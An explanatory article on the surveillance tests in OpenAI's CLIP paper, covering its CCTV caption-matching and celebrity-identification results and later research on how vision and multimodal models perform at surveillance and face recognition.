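# The surveillance tests in OpenAI's CLIP paper: CCTV images and celebrity identification

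## What CLIP does and why its authors tested it for surveillance

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model from the AI company OpenAI. It takes an image and a piece of text and outputs a number for how well the two match. Users can sort images into categories of their own choosing by writing a caption for each category and choosing the one that scores highest for each image. Earlier image classifiers mostly used a fixed list of categories, and anyone who wanted a different list had to collect labelled examples and train again.

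OpenAI announced CLIP in a blog post, *CLIP*, in January 2021 (on the 5th, according to Brems's *A Beginner's Guide to the CLIP Model*). The full paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), followed on 26 February and describes the method and a long series of experiments. Section 7 discusses the model's effects on society, and Section 7.2 reports two surveillance tests, one in which CLIP matched captions to frames from outdoor security cameras and another in which it identified celebrities in photographs.

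### Training on pairs of images and texts

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, using the text that accompanied each one, so nobody had to label them for the purpose. OpenAI notes that more than 25,000 workers annotated the 14 million images in ImageNet, a well-known labelled collection.

CLIP has two neural networks, called encoders. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The text encoder turns a text into an embedding of the same length, so a program can compare the two directly. Training adjusts both encoders until an image's embedding is similar to that of the text it was paired with and dissimilar to those of other images' texts.

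The procedure works in batches. The slides that Radford and colleagues showed at ICML, a machine-learning conference, give the batch size as 32,768 pairs. The encoders produce an embedding for each image and each text, and the program computes the similarity of every image to every text. The result is a grid of about a billion scores, in which the true pairs lie on the diagonal. The training objective rewards high scores on the diagonal and low scores everywhere else. Put differently, for each image the model has to pick out the one text among 32,768 that came with it, and for each text the one image. The program then nudges both encoders in the direction that would have improved the result and moves on to the next batch. It went through the whole collection 32 times, or 12.8 billion images in all. At one image per second, Radford and colleagues calculate, that would take 405 years. (On 256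 graphics processors, the best model took two weeks.)

OpenAI had first tried a more obvious approach, training the model to write the text for each image. In small and medium-sized experiments, matching images with text was 4 to 10 times more efficient, as measured by later accuracy on ImageNet. But a model trained by matching can only rank descriptions that someone else has supplied, not write its own, and this restriction applies to both surveillance tests.

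OpenAI trained CLIP in several sizes, four of which appear in the celebrity test. RN50x4, RN50x16 and RN50x64 use an older type of image encoder, the ResNet, scaled up to roughly 4, 16 and 64 times the computation of the standard ResNet-50. ViT-L/14, the strongest of the four, uses a large Vision Transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It was still popular in 2026, when the page that hosts OpenAI's *Model Card* for it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about 6.4 million downloads for a single month.

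### How captions become a classifier

Zero-shot classification is sorting images into named categories without training on labelled examples of those categories. It takes very little work with CLIP. To separate photographs of dogs from those of cats, a user supplies the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the program checks which one the model scores as the better match for each image.

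The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. If $v$ is the embedding of the image and $t$ the embedding of the caption, then

$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $v\cdot t$ is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of $v$ as a vector. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is higher the more nearly the two vectors point in the same direction. This is the only point at which image and text meet in CLIP. The two encoders never exchange anything else.

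A second formula, the softmax, converts the similarities for a whole list of captions into probabilities. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) writes it out for an image $x$ and $C$ candidate categories:

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(\cos(v(x),t(c))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{c'=1}^{C}\exp\left(\cos(v(x),t(c'))/\tau\right)}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the embedding of the image, $t(c)$ is the embedding of the caption for category $c$, and $\tau$ is the "temperature", a constant learned in training. A small $\tau$ magnifies small differences in how well the captions match the image. The code in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository computes the scores by multiplying cosine similarities by 100, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.01.

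An invented example shows how strong the magnification is. Suppose a camera overlooks a car park and the user offers three captions, with these similarities to the image:

| Caption (invented) | Similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a car park with several cars" | 0.28 | 28 | about 95% |
| "an empty car park" | 0.25 | 25 | about 5% |
| "a school playground" | 0.20 | 20 | about 0.03% |

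The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. The second caption scores 3 below the first, so its weight relative to the first is $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$. The third scores 8 below the first, for a weight of $e^{-8}\approx 0.0003$. Dividing each weight by the total of roughly 1.05 gives the probabilities in the last column. A difference of 0.03 in similarity therefore makes the first caption about 20 times as probable as the second.

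Now delete the first caption from the list. The image is the same and so are the other two similarities, but "an empty car park" now gets more than 99%, for a picture with cars in it. The probabilities always add up to 100% over whatever captions the user happened to offer, so a high figure means that a caption beat its rivals. It does not mean that the caption is true. The softmax also has no built-in way to answer "none of these". (A user could add a caption to that effect, or reject images whose best similarity is low, but either is an extra decision with its own errors.)

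CLIP was a strong general-purpose classifier for 2021. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. But its weaknesses are relevant to security cameras. OpenAI reports that CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in an image or estimating the distance to the nearest car. It also struggled with fine distinctions, such as those between models of car.

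### "Roll your own classifier"

Radford and colleagues open Section 7 with this freedom to invent categories, which they call the ability to "roll your own classifier" without retraining. A user can give CLIP pictures of cats and dogs and ask for the cats, or give it pictures from a department store and ask for the shoplifters. The paper describes the second task as one with significant social implications and for which AI may be unfit. The software handles both requests the same way, by ranking the words the user types.

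To build a shoplifter detector with an older system, someone first had to collect labelled pictures of shoplifters and non-shoplifters. Collecting them was an obstacle, but the pictures could be used to test the detector as well as train it. CLIP doesn't need such a collection, so its users have much less occasion to check whether a detector works. Its developers can't test in advance every category that someone might think up. Radford and colleagues compare CLIP to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, because such models have a vast range of abilities, many of which become clear only after somebody tests for them.

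CLIP's results depend heavily on which categories the user offers and how the user defines them, decisions the authors call "class design". In one experiment, they had CLIP assign each of 10,000 images from FairFace, a collection of photographs of faces, to a label from a list. Fourteen of the labels combined a race with a gender. The authors added three labels related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four for animals ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). CLIP gave one of these seven labels to about 32.3% of the images of people aged 0 to 20. When the authors added the label "child" and ran the test again, the share fell to about 8.7%.

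Both runs used the same model and photographs, but the second added "child" to the list of labels. The rate of crime-related and non-human labels fell from 35.0% to 4.3% for children aged 3 to 9, from 29.5% to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19, and from 16.3% to 15.0% for people in their twenties. This is probably because the softmax scores each label relative to the others on the list. The first list had no label for a young person, so a child's face matched every label about equally poorly, and an offensive one needed only a slight edge to be chosen. "Child" was a better match for small children, a partial match for teenagers and no match for adults, so adding it didn't remove the model's underlying tendency to assign offensive labels.

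The authors chose labels such as "orangutan" for their potential to demean, and no sensible product would offer them for a face. They also say that their experiments are not comprehensive. The 32.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often CLIP would apply demeaning labels to young people in ordinary use. The size of the drop is more useful, because someone listing labels for a shop camera could easily forget to include children, and the output would not show that a category was missing. *Evaluating CLIP*, a follow-up paper by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), concludes that users need education in how to design classes carefully.

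Later models of the same kind are still sensitive to how categories are worded. SigLIP, a prominent successor, replaces the softmax in CLIP's training objective with a sigmoid, as *TRACER* (2026) explains. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tested its second version, SigLIP 2, and found that accuracy still depended on which names were used for the same categories. Names that OpenAI had revised worked better than the originals from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. More detailed descriptions don't reliably improve accuracy either. In *Language as a Label*, Tang and Jacob (2025) had several models sort 285 photographs of people into sitting, standing, and walking or running. When they described the postures more specifically, the accuracy of MetaCLIP 2, one of the two best models in the test, fell from 68.8% to 55.1%. The weaker SigLIP, however, improved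 on the ambiguous postures when the descriptions mentioned bodily cues. The set of images is small, but a camera operator might well ask about posture, and it would have been hard to guess beforehand which wording suited which model. A survey of earlier work in *MYOPIA* (2026) adds that performance still often declines when a list contains many categories with similar meanings.

### Why surveillance

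Radford and colleagues were also concerned because many of CLIP's abilities are, in their word, "omni-use". Their example is reading text in images, which can be used to make scanned documents searchable, power screen-reading software or read number plates. Earlier sections of the paper measured CLIP's accuracy at recognising actions, classifying objects, working out where a photograph was taken and reading emotions from faces. The authors point out that all of these abilities can serve surveillance, although none of the benchmarks had that purpose.

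OpenAI had made a version of this argument before. Jack Clark, who later co-wrote the CLIP paper, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2018 that much of current AI was "dual use" (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). He said the technology that diagnoses tumours from X-rays can also be used to train systems that surveil or target individuals. Because such software spreads widely and runs on ordinary computers, Clark doubted that traditional controls would work and put more hope in ethical norms among developers. In his example, someone still has to train the surveillance system, but by 2021 OpenAI had CLIP, which could be used for some tasks without that step.

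Surveillance was thus a natural place to try the kind of assessment that Section 7 recommends, in which researchers study a model in a particular setting and don't rely on general benchmarks alone. The authors give two aims for Section 7.2. They wanted to draw other researchers' attention to the possible future effects of increasingly general vision models, and to help develop "norms and checks" around them. A company that publishes its model's accuracy on security-camera footage might seem to be advertising it, so they state that including surveillance does not indicate enthusiasm for the field. They write that they chose surveillance because its importance to society makes it worth trying to make predictions about. The model card is consistent with this, since it rules out surveillance uses however well the model performs.

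## The test on CCTV images

For the first test, Radford and colleagues took 515 still images from 12 video sequences and had CLIP match them to captions. The sequences came from two public collections of outdoor surveillance footage, which other researchers had built to study events that unfold over time, such as someone loading a car.

### The footage

Sangmin Oh, Anthony Hoogs and colleagues describe the larger collection, VIRAT, in *A Large-scale Benchmark Dataset for Event Recognition in Surveillance Video* (2011). They wanted a benchmark for software that finds events in long, uncut recordings, since earlier collections often consisted of short clips of one person doing one thing. VIRAT has 29 hours of video with 23 types of event, including people getting into vehicles, opening car boots and entering buildings. About 25 hours come from fixed cameras, mostly on top of buildings, overlooking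 16 scenes that include car parks, construction sites and streets. The other four hours are aerial footage. In the fixed-camera footage, a person takes up about 7% of the frame's height on average, and sometimes as little as 2.3%.

The second collection is a single 44-minute recording of a traffic junction. Varadarajan and Odobez (2009) used it in *Topic Models for Scene Analysis and Abnormality Detection* to test software that learns a scene's usual activity without labels and flags departures from it. Idiap, the Swiss research institute that distributes the recording, lists some of these departures, including jaywalking, cars stopping past the line and a car entering a pedestrian area.

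VIRAT only partly fits Radford and colleagues' description of the images as low-resolution and the scenes as real, "with non-actors". Its fixed cameras recorded in high definition, although Oh and colleagues also supply reduced versions. Recruited actors appear in 4 of the 16 ground scenes and throughout the aerial footage. The junction video is low-resolution, at 360 by 288 pixels. Radford and colleagues don't list their 12 sequences, so readers can't tell how many images came from each source.

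### The three tasks

| Task | Captions to choose from | Chance level | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse classification | at least 6 | at most 17% | 91.8% |
| Stress test | at least 7 | at most 14% | 51.1% |
| Fine-grained classification | 2 | 50% | "near random" |

In coarse classification, CLIP had to choose the caption that described the main subject of the image, such as an empty car park or a school campus. Radford and colleagues wrote the captions themselves.

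For the stress test, OpenAI added at least one caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a car park with a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the close caption for 40.7% of the images. Together, these figures equal the 91.8% accuracy in the first task. OpenAI doesn't report results image by image, but the match suggests that CLIP still recognised the same scenes and failed only on the added detail.

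That makes 14% a poor yardstick for the stress test. A model that recognised the scene every time CLIP did, and then tossed a coin between the right caption and a single close one, would score about 46%. CLIP scored 5 points more than that. (If some images had several close captions, the coin-tosser would do worse and CLIP's lead would be larger.)

The invented car-park example from the previous section shows how one caption can have so large an effect. Add a fourth caption with a similarity of 0.279, just below the best one:

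| Caption (invented) | Similarity | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a car park with several cars" | 0.280 | about 95% | about 51% |
| "a car park with several vans" | 0.279 | – | about 46% |
| "an empty car park" | 0.250 | about 5% | about 2.5% |
| "a school playground" | 0.200 | about 0.03% | about 0.02% |

The new caption's weight relative to the first is $e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$, so the two split nearly all the probability between them. The right caption still wins here, but by a margin so thin that a shadow on the tarmac or a change of wording could reverse it. (That 51% is a probability for one image. Its resemblance to the 51.1% accuracy, a share of many images, is a coincidence.)

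In the fine-grained classification task, CLIP had to choose between two captions that differed in a small feature, such as a person standing in the corner. The paper describes the result only as "near random" and gives no exact figure. One would have been useful because, of the three tasks, this is the closest to what a security guard would want. A guard already knows that a fixed camera overlooks a car park and needs to know whether someone is in it.

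### How far to trust the numbers

The 91.8% accuracy depends on the wrong captions as much as on the right ones. A car park is easier to tell from a school campus than from another car park. Section 7.2 gives only a few examples of the captions, so readers can't judge how hard the choices were. The people who wrote the captions also knew what they were testing.

If the 515 images were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval around 91.8% would run from about 89% to 94%. The true uncertainty must be greater, because frames from the same sequence show the same place from the same angle, often minutes or seconds apart, and a model that misreads one will probably misread the next.

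The confidence interval could be much wider if the errors were concentrated in one sequence. CLIP got about 42 images wrong, and an average sequence contributed about 43, so one misread scene could account for every error. The test would then amount to 11 successes in 12 attempts, for which a standard 95% interval runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. The published totals allow this possibility, but the paper doesn't report how the errors were distributed. In the stress test, the wrong choices of a close caption would fill about five average sequences.

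Radford and colleagues also ran no other model on the same images, so there is no way to tell whether the fine-grained task was hard for CLIP in particular or for any software given those frames. The evidence that CLIP is weak on detail comes mostly from other research.

### Why small things and attributes get lost

An image loses some detail before it reaches CLIP. In the usual preparation, which Chew, Huang and colleagues describe in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), a program scales the image until its shorter side is, for instance, 224 pixels long, then cuts out the central square. In a full high-definition frame from VIRAT, a person of average height would shrink to about 16 pixels tall, slightly more than the height of one of ViT-L/14's 14-pixel patches. The crop would also discard 44% of the frame's width. Section 7.2 doesn't state how the test images were prepared. If they were prepared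 this way, the crop may have removed people standing in the corners of wide frames.

The image encoder then condenses whatever remains into one embedding, which represents objects away from the centre least well. Chew and colleagues tested CLIP models on photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. The models had to choose whether each picture showed the object, the furniture, both, or a distractor. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 correctly chose "both" for 94.2% of the photographs in which the object was on the furniture, near the centre, and for 76.7% of the others. ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model, did so for 62.9% and 31.9%. A gap remained in artificial images where the object was always the same size, though the plotted results for those come from OpenCLIP, a family of similar models. The parts of the network that handle individual patches still registered the off-centre objects,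 so the loss occurred when the network pooled the patches into a single embedding.

Drawing red boxes around objects recovered some of the loss in several other models. It did not improve ViT-L/14's off-centre accuracy, and it lowered ViT-B/32's by 10 points.

CLIP also gets steadily worse at matching images to text as the largest object in the image gets smaller, according to *DetailCLIP* (2022). *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that CLIP barely finds the person in a picture dominated by a plane, motorcycle or bus. It attributes this to training on web captions, which lead the encoder to focus on the most prominent object and its setting. That focus suits web pictures, but security footage has viewpoints that are rare in social media video and activity far from the camera, as *Out the Window* (2019) points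 out.

Attributes such as colour raise a further problem, because CLIP compares the whole image with the whole caption through a single dot product. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no amount of training can fully solve it. Suppose an image shows a car and a van. For its embedding to match "car" and "van" better than it matches any other object, they show, it has to be roughly the sum of the embeddings for a car alone and a van alone, scaled back to length 1. In simplified form, if colours add in the same way, then

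$$v(\text{red car, white van})\;\propto\; v(\text{red})+v(\text{car})+v(\text{white})+v(\text{van})\;\propto\; v(\text{white car, red van})$$

where $\propto$ means "points in the same direction as". The two images get the same embedding, and no caption can tell them apart. Kang and colleagues prove similar conflicts for the positions of objects and for negation, which is awkward for anyone who wants to ask whether something is absent.

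The proof concerns an idealised model with a limited stock of concepts, which the real CLIP doesn't fully match. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP's image embeddings keep some record of which attribute belongs to which object. Simple classifiers trained on embeddings of artificial scenes could identify the attributes with an accuracy of about 0.9 when there were two objects, and about 0.6 when there were many. CLIP behaves as if the caption were an unordered bag of words only when it matches images to text.

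Either weakness could produce the errors in the stress test. If the white car is the only one in the car park, CLIP only has to detect its colour, but a distant car may affect the embedding too little for that. If there is also a red van, the embedding contains both "red" and "car", so the wrong caption fits almost as well as the right one.

### Later tests on surveillance footage

A later benchmark, *SOVABench* (Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2026), tests CLIP itself on some of the same footage. It uses clips of vehicle-related actions from VIRAT and a similar collection, MEVA. Given one clip, a model had to rank the others so that those showing the same kind of action came first. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the matching clips are nearer the top. ViT-L/14 scored 29.1, against 3.4 for a random order. On the finer task of distinguishing opposite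 actions, such as opening and closing a boot, it scored 51.3, against 50.3 for chance.

The researchers had cropped the clips around the action, so small figures in a wide frame can't be the main reason CLIP did poorly. A more basic problem was that they represented each clip by the average of its frames' embeddings, which doesn't depend on the order of the frames. But newer multimodal models, which take in images or video and answer in words, hardly did better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on opposite actions, 53.9.

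Models also do worse on specific questions than on general ones when tested on traffic camera images. In *MITS*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 170,400 images from about 1,100 traffic cameras and tested seven multimodal models. Before any extra training, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 0.84 out of 1 on questions about the background, 0.79 on recognising objects and events, 0.66 on counting and 0.58 on locating things. This comparison is rough because each kind of question had its own scoring method. Comparing questions about people with questions about vehicles is fairer, because both sets included the same kinds of question. The scores were 0.67 for people and 0.74 for vehicles.

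Training on the collection raised the average score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 0.73 to 0.93, and its score for people from 0.64 to 0.91. The test images came from the same collection, so the gain may be smaller on images from unfamiliar cameras. The gain still suggests that much of the weakness comes from a lack of suitable training data, which zero-shot classification is supposed to avoid the need to collect.

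The task closest to CLIP's fine-grained one is in *VESSI*, where Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked four multimodal models yes-or-no questions about frames from real crime footage, such as whether a frame showed fighting. People had judged whether the activity was visible in 5,909 frames from 65 videos.

| Model | "Yes" when the activity was visible | "Yes" when it was not | Average of the two accuracies |
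|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 59% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 62% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 56% |

The last column, calculated here from the other two, averages the share of correct answers on frames with and without the activity. Random guessing would score 50%. InstructBLIP detects nearly every case because it answers "yes" for nearly every frame, while Qwen2.5-VL rarely raises a false alarm but misses three cases in four. The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Cavasin and colleagues asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the activity, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of frames. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 as its image encoder, so it may share some of CLIP's weaknesses. All four models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, and the best systems of late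 2026 could well do better. Many of these activities are also hard to identify from one frame.

The task is still difficult with short video clips. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite one to three seconds of surveillance video and asked whether anything abnormal was happening. With one typical prompt and three-second clips from the ShanghaiTech collection, every alarm was justified, but the model caught only 4% of the abnormal clips. When the researchers named the anomalies to look for, such as fighting, it caught 53%, and 81% of its alarms were justified. The prompt's wording mattered here much as class design does for CLIP, even though Gemini needs no list of candidate classes. An operator can write such a prompt only if they know what to look for. The best result on a second collection, CHAD, was weaker, with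 an F1 score (which combines the two measures) of 0.48, compared with 0.64 on ShanghaiTech.

Saha, Mannan and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* by using separate software to help the multimodal model with small objects. Qwen3-VL-32B first makes a quick pass over a clip to estimate when a collision happens. Detection and tracking software then marks each vehicle around that moment, and the model processes the clip again with the vehicles' identities and coordinates. On 2,027 real CCTV clips, without any training for the task, the system scored 0.504 out of 1 for identifying the time, place and type of collision together, compared with 0.412 for the best of the benchmark organisers' own systems.

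## The test on celebrity names

The CCTV test covered places and objects, and the second test required CLIP to identify people. Radford and colleagues used photographs from CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 images of some 10,000 celebrities, and gave CLIP 100, 1,000 or 2,000 names to choose from for each photograph. The names served as captions, and only CLIP's first choice counted.

| Model | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
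|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| RN50x64 | 56.4% | 39.5% | 38.4% |
| RN50x16 | 52.7% | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| RN50x4 | 52.8% | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| Random guessing | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

With 100 names to choose from, CLIP's ViT-L/14 model was right 59 times as often as random guessing, and with 2,000 names, 844 times as often. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because someone who could tell only the person's sex and rough age might cut a list of 100 names to 20 and be right 5% of the time. CLIP did far better, so it must have linked many particular people with their names.

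Radford and colleagues don't give the wording of the captions, explain how they chose the names, or say whether the longer lists included the shorter ones. The number of photographs is also unclear. They mention 8,000 images when reporting the 100-name result, but CelebA has only about 20 images per person, so 100 people would supply about 2,000. The photographs may have shown more than 100 people, with a separate list of names for each photograph, or 8,000 may have been the size of a larger pool.

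### Why doubling the list cost so little

ViT-L/14's accuracy fell 15.9 percentage points when the list grew from 100 names to 1,000, but only 1.1 points when it grew from 1,000 to 2,000. The other three models show the same pattern. Radford and colleagues don't explain it.

The first step was a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings, so accuracy fell by an average of 4.8 points per doubling. A steady loss per doubling is common in face recognition. In a 2002 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, the best system identified 85% of people from a database of 800, 83% from 1,600 and 73% from 37,437, a loss of two to three points per doubling. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* describes the same kind of decline. But if CLIP had followed this pattern, its accuracy would have fallen by nearly 5 points in the last doubling.

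A result from Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2016), in *How many faces can be recognized?*, helps with the rest. For a given photograph, let $u$ be the probability that a wrong name drawn at random scores lower than the right one. On a list of $k$ names, the right one has to beat $k-1$ others, so the expected accuracy is the average of $u^{k-1}$ over all photographs:

$$A(k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u^{k-1}\right]$$

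Zheng and colleagues prove this for certain kinds of classifier, assuming that the classes on short and long lists are drawn in the same way. The reasoning also applies to CLIP, because a name's score doesn't depend on which other names are on the list.

Suppose, with invented figures, that CLIP always ranks the correct name first for 42% of the photographs. For the other 58%, a random wrong name scores higher than the correct one 1.2% of the time. With 100 names to choose from, CLIP identifies about 30% of these harder photographs correctly, since $0.988^{99}\approx 0.30$, and total accuracy is about 60%. With 1,000 names, it gets almost none of them right, and accuracy falls to 42%. Doubling the list to 2,000 names has almost no further effect, because CLIP already gets nearly all of the harder photographs wrong.

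These figures are close to the measured ones, which suggests that CLIP could recognise some of the celebrities very well and others hardly at all. But the choice of names could produce the same pattern, for instance if the second thousand names belonged to people who were easier for CLIP to recognise. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) notes that the rate of decline varies with the classifier and the data.

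Accuracy might not stay near 42% on longer lists. For example, if a random wrong name has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring higher than the right one, the right name would rank first 98% of the time on a list of 2,000 names but almost never on a list of a million.

### How CLIP learned the names

OpenAI gathered CLIP's training data using a list of 500,000 search terms. It kept images whose accompanying text contained one of the terms, up to 20,000 per term. Radford and colleagues started the list with every word that appears at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They added pairs of words that often occur together, terms from WordNet, and the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Well-known actors and singers have such articles, so many of their names were probably search terms.

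The collection averages 800 pairs per term, so most terms fell far short of the limit. But a few hundred captioned photographs of an actor still give a model a lot of practice at matching the face to the name, because those two recur while the setting and the rest of the caption vary.

The test was zero-shot, but CLIP's training data very probably included images of many of these people with their names attached. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that the zero-shot accuracy of models like CLIP on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of how often the concept appeared in the training data. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required several times as many examples.

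OpenAI may have trained CLIP on some of the test photographs. Pictures of celebrities circulate widely online, so OpenAI could have collected some of the CelebA images with captions naming the person. Section 7.2 contains no check for this overlap.

### Will stronger models need fewer photographs?

Celebrities appear in far more online images than most people do. Radford and colleagues hypothesise that models will need fewer training images to link a face with a name as they become more powerful. If so, models could start to name little-known people even if nobody put more pictures of them online.

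Radford and colleagues cite the results in the table above, where the strongest model did best. But they didn't sort the celebrities by how often each appeared in the training images, so the results don't show how many images of a person CLIP needed. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with computing power. RN50x16 uses about four times as much computation as RN50x4 but did slightly worse on all three lists, though even with 8,000 photographs a difference of a point or less could be noise. RN50x64 beat RN50x4 by 3.6 points on the shortest list and 1.1 on the longest.

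Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, came closer to a direct test. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so the researchers used OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and searched its captions for each person's name. They tested 144 celebrities who appeared fewer than 300 times each and eight who didn't appear at all.

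The researchers gave the model up to 30 photographs of each celebrity and a choice of 1,000 names. They repeated this with 21 caption templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. For each template, the model's answer was the name it chose for the most photographs, and a person counted as recognised if at least one of the 21 answers was correct. By this standard, ViT-L/14 recognised about three in five of the people with 25 to 50 images in the training data.

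The researchers also trained models on a smaller collection of 2.8 million image-text pairs, to which they added a set number of images of each person. The models recognised about two people in three when given ten images of each, and one model still recognised 24.9% when given a single image of each.

These figures can't be compared with the 43.3% that CLIP scored on 1,000 CelebA names, because that test used one photograph at a time. Suppose a model gets the right name for only 6 of someone's 30 photographs and spreads its other 24 answers over 20 different names. Its accuracy on single photographs is 20%, but the right name still wins the vote. The model also gets 21 chances, one for each template. The method suits Hintersdorf and colleagues' purpose of finding out whether a model had trained on images of a person whose name the tester already knows, but it is a poor guide to how often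 a model could name a stranger from one picture.

The wrong names may have been easier to reject, too. Hintersdorf and colleagues made them by combining common American first names and surnames at random, whereas the CelebA lists consisted of celebrities' names. A model might favour a celebrity's name partly because that name appeared in the captions of similar photographs, even if the model had not learned the face especially well. The models recognised none of the eight absent celebrities, who were all European, so standing out from the American names was not enough for a name to be chosen. This doesn't show whether familiarity from captions helped, because those eight names were missing from the captions too.

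On LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 had a recognition rate 11.75% higher than ViT-B/32's and 3.6% higher than ViT-B/16's, but model size made no noticeable difference on the smaller collection. The experiments show that a few dozen images can be enough for a model to recognize someone, which is worrying for people who are not famous. They give weaker support to the prediction that the number of images needed will keep falling.

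### Matching faces with faces

Someone with a photograph of the person they are looking for does not need names. Bhat and Jain (2023), in *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, computed embeddings for all 202,599 images in CelebA and found the most similar other image for each. With ViT-L/14, that image showed the same person 80.95% of the time, compared with 87.61% for a standard Python face-recognition package.

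CLIP was nearly twice as accurate at matching photographs of the same person as it had been at choosing among 2,000 names, even though CelebA contains 10,177 people. Its image embeddings evidently hold more information about identity than matching images to names reveals. Part of the difference may come from the test's design, since each person had about 19 other photographs and a match counted as correct if any of them ranked first. Some of these may have been taken on the same occasion as the photograph being matched, with the same clothes and background.

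Accuracy didn't rise steadily with model size here either. It peaked with ViT-L/14 and was lower for the larger ViT-H/14 and ViT-G/14. Other developers trained those two models on different data, so size may not be the reason for their lower accuracy.

Bhat and Jain also warn that an image search engine built on CLIP could accidentally work as a face recognition system. They used 1,000 CelebA photographs to search an index of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. For 728 of the photographs, the search returned at least three images similar enough to count as the same person. They then altered those photographs with Fawkes, a tool meant to protect people from face recognition, and 84% still returned at least one match. When they used LowKey, a similar tool, 78% did.

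### People who are on no list

The CelebA test was closed-set identification, meaning that the person in each photograph was always on the list of names. Most people who walk past a surveillance camera are not on any list, so a useful system also has to decide when to give no name, which is called open-set identification. If CLIP were used as it was in the CelebA test, it would give every passer-by a celebrity's name. Requiring a minimum similarity would help, but raising it to reduce false alarms also makes the system miss more people who are on the list.

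Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, tested how well a version of CLIP's ViT-L/14 and AdaFace, a specialist face recognition model, could tell whether two faces belonged to the same person. They used web photographs of 50,000 people. When they set the threshold so that one in 10,000 pairs of different people passed as a match, CLIP identified 31% of the true matches and AdaFace identified 99%.

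Imagine a watch list of 1,000 photographs and a camera that films 10,000 strangers a day. Each stranger's face goes through 1,000 comparisons, so even a rare error adds up. If the comparisons are independent, Sony and colleagues' rates imply the following:

| Chance of a false match per comparison | Strangers flagged per day | Listed people caught by CLIP | Listed people caught by AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
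| 1 in 10,000 | about 950 | 31% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 24% | 98% |

The real results would probably be worse for both models, because people don't pose for security cameras.

CLIP also relies more on what surrounds the face. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a common benchmark of web photographs, Sony and colleagues found that CLIP recognized 63% of true matches in tightly cropped images and 71% in looser ones that included hair, shoulders and background. AdaFace's rate fell from 99% to 77% with the looser crops because it was trained on tight ones. This context could also have helped CLIP on CelebA, but it would be less useful for finding someone who has changed clothes.

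Extra training can close much of the gap between CLIP and specialist face recognition models. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) reports that general vision models did poorly on face recognition without extra training, but a version of CLIP trained further on faces, bodies and objects came close to a specialist model on the LFW face benchmark. CLIP's zero-shot scores are therefore a poor guide to how well it could identify people after a developer trained it on labelled faces.

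### Chatbots and faces

Unlike CLIP, multimodal models that generate text can name a person without a list of candidate names. Tests of how well they recognise faces have had mixed results.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked open models whether two photographs showed the same person. The best, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1% over six sets of photographs, compared with 97.3% for a specialist model and 50% for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 66.9% with 3 billion parameters to 76.6% with 7 billion, then fell to 70.3% with 32 billion.

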